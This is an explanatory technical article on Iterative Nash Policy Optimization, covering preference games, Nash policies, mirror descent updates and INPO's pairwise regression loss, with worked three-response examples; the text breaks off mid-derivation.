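# Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO): mirror descent on preference games with a pairwise loss

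## Alignment as a game between two policies

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) is an algorithm for fine-tuning a language model on pairwise preferences, which are judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Tencent AI Lab proposed it in June 2024. The machine learning conference ICLR selected their paper, *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, for an oral presentation in 2025.

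Most methods for training on preferences assume that every response has a hidden score and that people tend to choose the response with the higher score. INPO drops this assumption and treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The goal is a model that no opponent can reliably beat, and INPO looks for it by having the model play against itself for several rounds.

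A *policy* $\pi$ is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over the responses $y$ to a prompt. Training starts from a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Each prompt has its own distribution, so the formulas below are for a single prompt and omit it from the notation.

### Training on a score

The standard route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a reward $R(y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ to

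$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{R(y)} + e^{R(y')}} = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Developers fit a reward model to a collection of human comparisons and then train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ shifts probability to responses that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\tau$ controls the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy can drift to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the rewards are unreliable.

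Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this procedure needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The penalized objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\tau},$$

where the normalizing constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute that sum for text. Taking logarithms, though, gives $R(y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \tau \log Z$, and the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference of two rewards, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

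$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. INPO also compares two responses so that $Z$ cancels, but it does not assume the Bradley-Terry model.

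### Preferences that no score can express

Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ equal $R(y) - R(y')$. Going once around three responses, the differences cancel:

$$[R(b)-R(a)] + [R(c)-R(b)] + [R(a)-R(c)] = 0.$$

The reward of $b$ minus that of $a$, the reward of $c$ minus that of $b$, and the reward of $a$ minus that of $c$ sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Therefore, no choice of rewards makes $b$ beat $a$, $c$ beat $b$ and $a$ beat $c$, each more than half the time.

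Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, a later paper that builds on INPO, use a small case of exactly this kind, with three possible responses and

$$P(b \succ a) = 0.9, \qquad P(c \succ b) = 0.9, \qquad P(a \succ c) = 0.8.$$

Under Bradley-Terry, the first two numbers imply odds of 81 to 1 for $c$ over $a$, or 98.8%, but the true figure is 20%. If a developer fits the model by maximum likelihood, with equally many comparisons of each pair, it ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last. It predicts 53% for $b$ over $a$, 53% for $c$ over $b$ and 57% for $c$ over $a$. A policy trained on these rewards with a weak enough penalty will answer $c$ nearly every time, and a policy that always answers $a$ will beat it about four times in five.

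The ranking also depends on which pairs the judge saw. Without the comparisons of $a$ with $b$, the fit ranks $a$ first, and without those of $b$ with $c$, it ranks $b$ first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the comparisons, because it scores each response against the other responses in the data. A model that predicts the preference from both responses has no such dependence in the ideal case, although with finite data it can still be more accurate on some pairs than on others.

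It is less clear how often real preferences look like this. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1954 and 1969 as evidence that people's choices can be intransitive. Munos and colleagues say more cautiously that the question has long been studied. But the argument doesn't depend on individuals being intransitive, because a population can produce a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Liu and colleagues illustrate cycles with the question of how best to spend a Sunday. A population might have three equally large groups, where the first ranks the options as outdoors, reading, television, the second as reading, television, outdoors, and the third as television, outdoors, reading. Two thirds of the population would then prefer outdoors to reading, two thirds reading to television, and two thirds television to outdoors.

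Bradley-Terry can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half the population follows a Bradley-Terry model with odds of 9 to 1 for $b$ over $a$ and for $c$ over $b$, and the other half is indifferent, so everyone either agrees on the order or has no opinion. Overall, 70% prefer $b$ to $a$ and 70% prefer $c$ to $b$. A single Bradley-Terry model would then imply that 84% prefer $c$ to $a$, but in the mixed population only 74% do.

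Zhang and colleagues add an empirical argument. Bradley-Terry reward models reach about 70% accuracy, and models that compare two responses directly do clearly better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some errors are unavoidable where people disagree, and a model that takes both responses as input may do better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, maximizing expected reward can differ from maximizing win rate if a constraint prevents the policy from always choosing the best response. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are $0$, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and allow only policies that give the first response twice the probability of the second. Among these, the policy with the highest expected reward gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. A policy that always gives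 the third response has a lower expected reward but wins 50.5% of head-to-head comparisons against that policy.

### The original game

INPO assumes only a *preference oracle*, which is a person or model that prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability $P(y \succ y')$. Each query returns one verdict, drawn at random with that probability. The two probabilities for a pair sum to one, $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$, but the probabilities for different pairs need not be related. One can read $P(y \succ y')$, as Munos and colleagues do, as the share of people who would choose $y$.

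Averaging over the opponent's responses gives the *expected win rate* of a response against the current policy $\pi_t$, the model at round $t$ of training:

$$p_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Averaging over both sides gives the win rate of one policy over another, $P(\pi \succ \pi')$.

Munos and colleagues turned these quantities into a game. Two players each choose a policy, and the first receives $P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)$ while the second receives $1 - P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2)$. A *Nash policy* $\pi^*$ is a best response to itself, meaning that no other policy does better against an opponent who plays $\pi^*$. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. We call this game, which has no KL terms, the *original game*.

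The reason to want a Nash policy is a guarantee with a two-line proof. Take any competing policy $\pi$.

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \;\le\; P(\pi^* \succ \pi^*) = \tfrac12 \quad \text{($\pi^*$ is a best response to itself, and every policy ties with itself)}$$

$$\text{hence}\quad P(\pi^* \succ \pi) = 1 - P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \;\ge\; \tfrac12.$$

The idea is older than language models. Researchers who study dueling bandits, where a learner sees only comparisons between actions and never a reward, call the Nash policy the von Neumann winner, as Rafailov and colleagues mention. The guarantee holds only under the oracle's preferences, which may be flawed, and only against policies with the same set of possible responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because Zhang and colleagues restrict the game to those policies. If all of those responses are poor, the Nash policy will also be poor, even though it is the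 hardest to beat in the game.

In the three-response example no policy that always gives the same answer can be Nash, because each response loses to one of the others. Dropping one response doesn't help: of the two that remain, one beats the other and takes all the probability, and then the missing response beats it. A Nash policy must therefore use all three. Write its probabilities as $(\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each response must have an expected win rate of exactly one half against the mixture. If one had more, always playing it would beat the mixture; and since the mixture ties with itself, none can have less without another having more. This gives

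$$\begin{aligned}
a:&\quad 0.5\alpha + 0.1\beta + 0.8\gamma = 0.5\\
b:&\quad 0.9\alpha + 0.5\beta + 0.1\gamma = 0.5\\
c:&\quad 0.2\alpha + 0.9\beta + 0.5\gamma = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

Subtract $0.5(\alpha + \beta + \gamma) = 0.5$ from each line. The first becomes $0.3\gamma = 0.4\beta$, the second $\alpha = \gamma$, and the third repeats what the other two imply. So $\alpha : \beta : \gamma = 4 : 3 : 4$, and the Nash policy is

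$$\pi^* = \left(\tfrac{4}{11}, \tfrac{3}{11}, \tfrac{4}{11}\right),$$

the unique equilibrium that Liu and colleagues report. There is a pattern behind the numbers. Each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest it takes no part in. Response $b$ gets the smallest share because $a$ beats $c$ by less than the winners of the other two contests beat their opponents.

When a preference cycle comes from disagreement between people, mixing also makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in who is surveyed. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types, each of which cares about one pair of responses and is indifferent between the rest, which produces a cycle in the population's overall preferences. With equal shares, the Nash policy gives each response a probability of one third. If one type is slightly less common, the reward-based optimum always gives the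 same response, and if that type is slightly more common, it always gives a different one. The Nash probabilities change only slightly. Whether an assistant should spread its answers in proportion to such disagreements is a matter of judgment, and few people would want it to for a question of fact. But a policy that switches completely when the survey sample changes by a few people is hard to defend either way.

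### The KL penalty and what it costs

INPO does not solve the original game. It solves the *regularized game*, in which each player also pays for its distance from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \| \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player maximizes $J$ and the second minimizes it. The penalty in $J$ keeps both policies close to a reference policy, for the same reasons as in RLHF. A learned oracle is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, and developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalty also makes the Nash policy unique.

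The guarantee of one half now holds for $J$, no longer for the win rate. Write $\pi^*_\tau$ for the Nash policy of the regularized game. The same argument gives $J(\pi^*_\tau, \pi) \ge \tfrac12$ for every $\pi$, and rearranging yields

$$P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

$\pi^*_\tau$ still wins at least half the time against any opponent that stays as close to the reference policy as it does, or closer. Against an opponent that strays further, the guaranteed win rate falls in proportion to the extra divergence. With $\tau = 0.1$ and an opponent whose divergence is larger by 2, the guarantee is only 30%, though the actual win rate can be higher. Zhang and colleagues state the one-half property with the condition that the KL terms are negligible. Liu and colleagues treat the lost guarantee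 as the main defect of this family of methods and design COMAL to recover it. How far the penalty moves the equilibrium depends on $\tau$ and the reference policy, which the section on regularization covers.

To measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues use the *duality gap*. With $\rho$ for the opponent's policy, it is

$$\max_{\rho}\, J(\rho, \pi) \;-\; \min_{\rho}\, J(\pi, \rho).$$

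The first term is the best opponent's payoff against $\pi$ when the opponent is the first player, and the second is $\pi$'s payoff when the best opponent is the second player. Because the game is symmetric, the gap equals twice the amount by which the best opponent's payoff exceeds one half. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash policy. A policy with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ is an *$\epsilon$-approximate* Nash policy.

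In the original game ($\tau = 0$) of the three-response example, the policy that always answers $c$ loses to $a$ with probability 0.8, so its gap is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The uniform policy is close to equilibrium. Its best opponent always plays $c$ and wins 53.3% of the time, which gives a gap of about 0.07. The gap is zero at $(4/11, 3/11, 4/11)$.

### Why solving the game is hard for text

With three responses and a known table of preferences, finding the Nash policy takes a few lines of algebra. Finding it for a language model requires an iterative method. The usual methods, including the mirror descent step that INPO builds on, repeatedly shift probability toward responses that do well against the current policy, which requires the expected win rate $p_t(y)$ for every response $y$.

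In the example, each $p_t(y)$ is a sum of three terms. For text, it is an average over every response the current policy might give to the prompt, and old averages go out of date because the policy changes every round. The oracle's verdicts are also noisy. If it returns only a yes or no, estimating one response's win rate when it is near 50%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, takes roughly 100 comparisons against fresh samples, and training involves many thousands of prompts.

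It takes less work to estimate win rates by sampling $K$ responses to a prompt and comparing each with all the others. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the method most similar to INPO, relies on such estimates. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of $K$. Eight responses require 28 comparisons, but each estimated win rate is based on only seven of them.

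## The mirror descent update

Suppose for now that someone hands over the expected win rate $p_t(y)$ of every response, so that nothing has to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues solve this easier problem first, and the answer fixes the target for INPO's training loss. At round $t$ the opponent is the current policy $\pi_t$, and a candidate $\pi$ for the next round has the loss

$$\ell_t(\pi) = -P(\pi \succ \pi_t) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

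This is the candidate's win rate against $\pi_t$ with the sign flipped, plus the price of moving away from the reference policy.

### Greedy self-play

The obvious plan is to minimize $\ell_t$ in every round, which makes each policy the best response to the one before. On the three-response cycle this fails at once. Set $\tau = 0$ and start, as Liu and colleagues do, from probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The win rates against this policy are

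$$\begin{aligned}
p(a) &= 0.5(0.2) + 0.1(0.5) + 0.8(0.3) = 0.39\\
p(b) &= 0.9(0.2) + 0.5(0.5) + 0.1(0.3) = 0.46\\
p(c) &= 0.2(0.2) + 0.9(0.5) + 0.5(0.3) = 0.64
\end{aligned}$$

so the best response always answers $c$. The best response to that always answers $a$, which wins 80% of the time. Then comes $b$, which beats $a$ 90% of the time, then $c$ again, and the sequence repeats forever. Each policy beats its predecessor easily, yet none of them is any good. The starting policy had a duality gap of 0.28, and the greedy policies have gaps of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8.

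Iterative DPO, which reruns DPO each round on fresh samples, behaves much the same way in Liu and colleagues' simulation of this game. Each round ends with a nearly deterministic policy. The next batch of comparisons then favours a different response, and training shifts the policy to that response.

With $\tau > 0$ the greedy policy is no longer deterministic. It has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate in place of the reward:

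$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{p_t(y)/\tau}.$$

Whether this stops the jumping depends on $\tau$. With $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ as the reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$, the most likely response still cycles. Over the first five rounds it is $c$, $a$, $b$, $b$ and $c$.

A large enough $\tau$ does stop it. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that greedy play with a reference penalty converges geometrically if the part of the preferences that no score can explain is smaller than $\tau$. To measure that part here, write each contest as the winner's margin over one half: 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 going around the cycle. These sum to 1.1, whereas differences of scores cancel, so even the best-fitting scores miss some contest by at least $1.1/3 \approx 0.37$. Greedy play is therefore guaranteed to settle for any $\tau$ above 0.37. (The condition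 is sufficient, not necessary, so somewhat smaller values can work too.)

That is a much heavier penalty than anyone uses with INPO. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to about 0.0017 in their main experiments. At that value, a greedy update multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 400 for every percentage point of difference in win rate, which is almost the same as having no penalty.

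### Regret

Online learning is the study of players who must choose repeatedly before they know what they face. Its standard measure of failure is *regret*, the difference between the player's total loss and the total loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(\pi_t) - \ell_t(\pi)\big].$$

A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

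Greedy self-play doesn't qualify because its regret is linear. In the original game, each policy wins half the time against itself. But over the rounds $c, a, b$, a player who always answered $c$ would have won 50%, 20% and 90% of the time, an average of 53.3%. Greedy play therefore falls behind by an average of 1/30 of a win per round for as long as the cycle repeats.

Regret matters here because of what it implies about the average policy $\bar\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_t$, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random and lets it answer. With $\tau = 0$ the link is an identity. Averaging a fixed policy's win rates against $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ gives its win rate against $\bar\pi$, and every policy ties with itself, so

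$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T} = \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \tfrac12 .$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the best opponent against $\bar\pi$, which is half the duality gap of $\bar\pi$. So if the average regret goes to zero, the average policy approaches equilibrium. We can check this with greedy play, whose average policy is uniform over the three responses. Twice 1/30 is 0.067, which matches the gap found earlier for the uniform policy.

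When $\tau > 0$, the identity becomes an inequality. The KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of an average policy is at most the average of the divergences. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that the duality gap of $\bar\pi$ is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, uses averages by having each player respond to the mixture of all the opponent's past policies. The mixture converges to equilibrium in games like this one, but Munos and colleagues point out that a developer would have to store every past language model and generate text from all of them. Mirror descent plays against only the latest policy, and its regret is still small because it limits how far the policy moves in each round.

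### One step of mirror descent

Mirror descent replaces the loss by its linear approximation at $\pi_t$ and adds a second KL penalty, this time toward $\pi_t$ itself. The approximation needs the gradient, which has one component per response:

$$g_t(y) = -p_t(y) + \tau\left(\log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right).$$

A response has a low $g_t(y)$, and so deserves more probability, if it wins often against the current policy or if the current policy already gives it less probability than the reference policy does. The next policy is

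$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, g_t(y) + \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The weight $\eta$ controls how strongly the update penalizes moving away from the current policy, so a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step. With this penalty, the method is also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights. Its regret grows at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ when $\eta$ is matched to the number of rounds $T$, under conditions given in the section on convergence.

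The minimization has an exact solution. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged, so the derivative $g_t(y) + \eta\big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + 1\big)$ must be the same for every $y$. Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ and inserting the gradient gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\log \pi_{t+1}(y) &= \log \pi_t(y) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, g_t(y) + \text{const}\\
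&= \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, p_t(y) + \tfrac{\tau}{\eta} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \big(1 - \tfrac{\tau}{\eta}\big) \log \pi_t(y) + \text{const},
\end{aligned}$$

where the constant doesn't depend on $y$. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; e^{p_t(y)/\eta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}.$$

INPO is designed to carry out this update in every round. The first factor favours responses that win often, multiplying the odds between two responses by $e^{1/\eta}$ raised to the difference in their win rates. The other two factors form a *geometric mixture* of the reference policy and the current policy, a weighted average of their log-probabilities. A response with very low probability under either policy stays unlikely in the mixture, and a response with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never appears.

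As a numerical example of one step, let $\pi_t = \pi_{\text{ref}} = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $\eta = 1$. The two policies are equal, so their mixture is the same policy for any $\tau$, and the update just multiplies each probability by $e^{p_t(y)}$ and rescales.

| Response | Current probability | Win rate | $e^{p_t(y)}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1.477 | 0.295 | 0.178 |
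| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.584 | 0.792 | 0.478 |
| $c$ | 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.896 | 0.569 | 0.343 |

The products sum to $Z = 1.656$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the last column. Greedy play would have moved all the probability to $c$, whereas mirror descent moves about four percentage points. Although the Nash policy of the original game gives $a$ 36%, $a$ loses probability in this step because it loses badly to $b$, which is still the most common answer. But $a$ beats $c$, so its win rate rises as $c$ becomes more common, from 39% to 41% after this step.

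The size of the step is very sensitive to $\eta$. With $\eta = 10$, the probability of $c$ rises only from 30% to 30.4%. With $\eta = 0.1$ it rises to 75%, and with $\eta = 0.01$ the combined probability of the other two responses falls below one in ten million. Zhang and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.005$ after a search. With that value, an exact update in this example would be about as abrupt as greedy play, so we can't assume that mirror descent is stable at the settings used in practice. The result of training also depends on how closely a model fitted to a finite set of comparisons approximates the exact update.

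### What the ratio $\tau/\eta$ controls

The linear approximation hides a simpler description of the same step. The update above is also the exact solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - (\eta - \tau)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t),$$

as one can check by setting the derivatives equal in the same way. There is a total penalty weight of $\eta$, of which $\tau$ goes to the reference policy and the rest to the current policy. Zhang and colleagues give the two pulls different jobs: the pull toward $\pi_t$ keeps the rounds stable, and the pull toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ guards against reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the judge. The ratio $\tau/\eta$, which they set to one third, divides the penalty between the two. It should lie between 0 and 1, since beyond 1 the weight on $\pi_t$ would be negative and the update would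 push away from the current policy.

When $\tau/\eta = 1$, the pull toward $\pi_t$ vanishes and mirror descent reduces to the greedy update, the regularized best response to $\pi_t$, with all its problems when $\tau$ is small.

When $\tau/\eta = 0$, the update is plain multiplicative weights, $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{p_t(y)/\eta}$, and the reference policy has no effect after initialization. If $\eta$ grows while $\tau$ stays fixed, $\tau/\eta$ also goes to zero, but so does $p_t(y)/\eta$, so the policy stops changing.

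To see what the values in between do, start from $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and apply the update repeatedly:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Big(1 - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)^{t-s} p_s(y) + \text{const}.$$

The policy is the reference policy reweighted by a running total of past win rates, and each new round shrinks the weight of all earlier rounds in that total by a fraction $\tau/\eta$. If $\tau/\eta = 1/3$, the latest round has relative weight 1, the one before it 2/3, and the one before that 4/9. Only the latest round counts if $\tau/\eta = 1$, and all rounds count equally if $\tau/\eta = 0$.

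The second round of the example is the first where this makes a difference. With $\eta = 1$ and the same first step, the policy after two rounds is:

| $\tau/\eta$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.445 | 0.392 |
| 1/3 | 0.170 | 0.454 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.470 | 0.346 |

Without any pull toward the reference policy, $c$ keeps gaining at nearly the same pace, but with the full pull it hardly gains at all because each update starts again from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

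We can also use the running total to find the fixed points of the update. If the policy stops changing, so do the win rates, and their weights $1, 1-\tau/\eta, (1-\tau/\eta)^2, \dots$ add up to $\eta/\tau$. The policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{p(y)/\tau}$, where $p(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against that same policy. This makes it a regularized best response to itself, which is the Nash policy of the regularized game. So $\tau$ and the reference policy determine the fixed point, while $\eta$ affects the path the policy takes and whether it converges.

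With $\tau = 0$ the process may never arrive, even with small steps. In the three-response game every response ties with the Nash policy $\pi^*$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{p_t(y)/\eta} - \frac{1}{2\eta}.$$

The average of $p_t$ under $\pi_t$ is one half, and the log of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The right-hand side is therefore zero when all three win rates are equal and positive otherwise, so any step that changes the policy moves it away from the Nash policy. In the numerical step above, the divergence rises from 0.122 to 0.127. Liu and colleagues also find in simulation that mirror descent without a reference policy circles the equilibrium and doesn't settle. Regret can still be small, because the average of the policies can approach the equilibrium while the individual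 policies keep circling it.

Some of INPO's developers later dropped the explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty is unnecessary because each update already stays close to the previous policy. They concede that the final policy may not converge without it. Staying close to the previous policy also seems an incomplete replacement for the penalty, because many small updates can add up to a large departure from the starting model.

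### Nash-MD plays against the mixture

INPO's exact update wasn't new. Munos and colleagues had already written it down in 2023, as the standard method against which they compared their own algorithm, Nash-MD. Write $m_t$ for the geometric mixture,

$$m_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}.$$

In INPO's notation the two updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{INPO:} \quad & \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto m_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta\big)\\
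\text{Nash-MD:} \quad & \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto m_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ m_t)/\eta\big).
\end{aligned}$$

INPO's update differs from Nash-MD's only in the opponent. INPO measures win rates against the current policy, while Nash-MD measures them against the current policy moved part of the way back to the reference policy. In the example, the two methods' first steps are identical, and after the second, with $\tau/\eta$ at one third, no probability differs by more than 0.3 percentage points.

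Policies trained by ordinary regret minimization can oscillate around an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues changed the opponent to the mixture so that they could prove that the final policy converges. Zhang and colleagues later proved convergence for the version that plays against $\pi_t$, under an extra assumption about how far the policies move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The main practical difficulty with Nash-MD is sampling from $m_t$. Because $m_t$ is a geometric mixture, it multiplies the two models' probabilities, and its normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses. An ordinary weighted average would be easier to sample, since one could choose one of the two models at random according to the weights and have it write the response. To approximate $m_t$, Munos and colleagues average the two models' log-probabilities for the next token, sample a token, and repeat.

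The stand-in is a different distribution. Suppose responses have two tokens, and both models open with $X$ or $Y$ equally often. After $Y$ they agree, and each continues with 1 or 2 equally often. After $X$ one model continues with 1 nine times in ten and the other with 2 nine times in ten. The equal-weight geometric mixture of whole responses has unnormalized weights of

$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.05} = 0.15 \;\text{ for } X1 \text{ and } X2, \qquad \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.25} = 0.25 \;\text{ for } Y1 \text{ and } Y2,$$

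so it opens with $X$ only 37.5% of the time. The token-by-token version opens with $X$ half the time, because at the first token nothing reveals that the models will disagree later. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this discrepancy on the algorithm to future work. Koriyama and Liang analyse a mirror descent algorithm for the regularized game that also contains such a mixture, and they too call exact sampling from it difficult in practice.

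INPO avoids the problem because it generates text only from $\pi_t$. The mixture still appears in its update, but the update needs only the log-probabilities that two models assign to a given response, which are easy to compute.

Munos and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects real models on a text summarization task. They trained policies against opponents with different weights on the reference policy, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the summaries. A weight of zero is self-play, which INPO later used. The policy trained with weight 0.125 won 59% of its comparisons with the self-play policy, the one with 0.25 won 50%, and the one with 0.375 won 55%. The policy trained with weight 0.75 won only 31%, and one trained solely against the reference policy won 21%. On this evidence, training mainly against the reference policy is clearly a mistake. The case for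 a little mixing is weaker, because the results at small weights show no clear pattern and Munos and colleagues say they did not tune the settings of each method.

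## The pairwise loss and why it needs no win-rate estimates

The mirror descent update contains two quantities that nobody can compute for text: the normalizing constant $Z$ and the expected win rates $p_t(y)$. INPO removes $Z$ by comparing two responses, as DPO does. To remove the win rates, it also adapts an argument from IPO, an older method for fixed datasets.

### Comparing two responses

Give each response a score under the candidate policy $\pi$: its log-probability, minus the weighted average of its log-probabilities under the reference policy and the current policy,

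$$s(y) = \log\pi(y) - \tfrac{\tau}{\eta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{\eta}\big)\log\pi_t(y).$$

By the mirror descent update, the exact next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ has the scores $s(y) = p_t(y)/\eta - \log Z$. The term $\log Z$ is the same for every response, so it disappears when we subtract the score of a second response $y'$. The difference of the two scores is the *log-ratio margin*

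$$h_t(\pi, y, y') = s(y) - s(y').$$

It measures how strongly $\pi$ favours $y$ over $y'$, beyond what the geometric mixture of the reference policy and the current policy already does. A developer can evaluate it from the log-probabilities of two given responses under three models. For the exact next policy,

$$h_t(\pi_{t+1}, y, y') = \frac{p_t(y) - p_t(y')}{\eta}.$$

This turns the update into a regression problem. Draw pairs of responses from the current policy and penalize the squared distance between the candidate's margin and the correct one:

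$$L_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\bigg[\Big(\frac{p_t(y)-p_t(y')}{\eta} - h_t(\pi,y,y')\Big)^2\bigg].$$

The loss is zero at $\pi_{t+1}$, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no other policy has zero loss. Any policy with zero loss must have the correct margin for every pair of responses that $\pi_t$ can produce. This includes every pair possible under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because the update never sets a positive probability to zero. The correct margins determine the ratio of any two response probabilities, and because the probabilities sum to one, these ratios determine the policy.

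But the target still contains $p_t(y)$ and $p_t(y')$. Estimating them for each response would bring back the cost that INPO is supposed to avoid.

### Replacing the win rates by a constant

INPO draws two responses from $\pi_t$, asks the oracle once which is better, and labels them $y_w$ (preferred) and $y_l$ (rejected). It then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\big)^2\Big].$$

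The *target margin* $1/(2\eta)$ is the same for all pairs, however strongly one response is preferred over the other. Zhang and colleagues state in Proposition 6 that this loss and $L_t(\pi)$ differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on $\pi$. The two losses therefore have the same minimizer and, in expectation, the same gradient.

To prove it, multiply out both squares. Each gives the square of the margin, a cross term, and the square of the target.

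The squared targets don't involve $\pi$, so they go into the constant. The squared margins agree because $h_t$ is antisymmetric: exchanging the two responses flips its sign, which squaring removes. It therefore makes no difference whether we list the responses in the order of sampling or with the winner first. Only the cross terms remain, and they are

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_t(\pi,y_w,y_l)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{2}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_t(y)-p_t(y'))\,h_t(\pi,y,y')\big].$$

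Start with the labelled pairs. The winner is $y$ with probability $P(y\succ y')$ and $y'$ otherwise, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[h_t(\pi,y_w,y_l)] &= \mathbb{E}\big[P(y\succ y')\,h_t(\pi,y,y') + (1-P(y\succ y'))\,h_t(\pi,y',y)\big]\\
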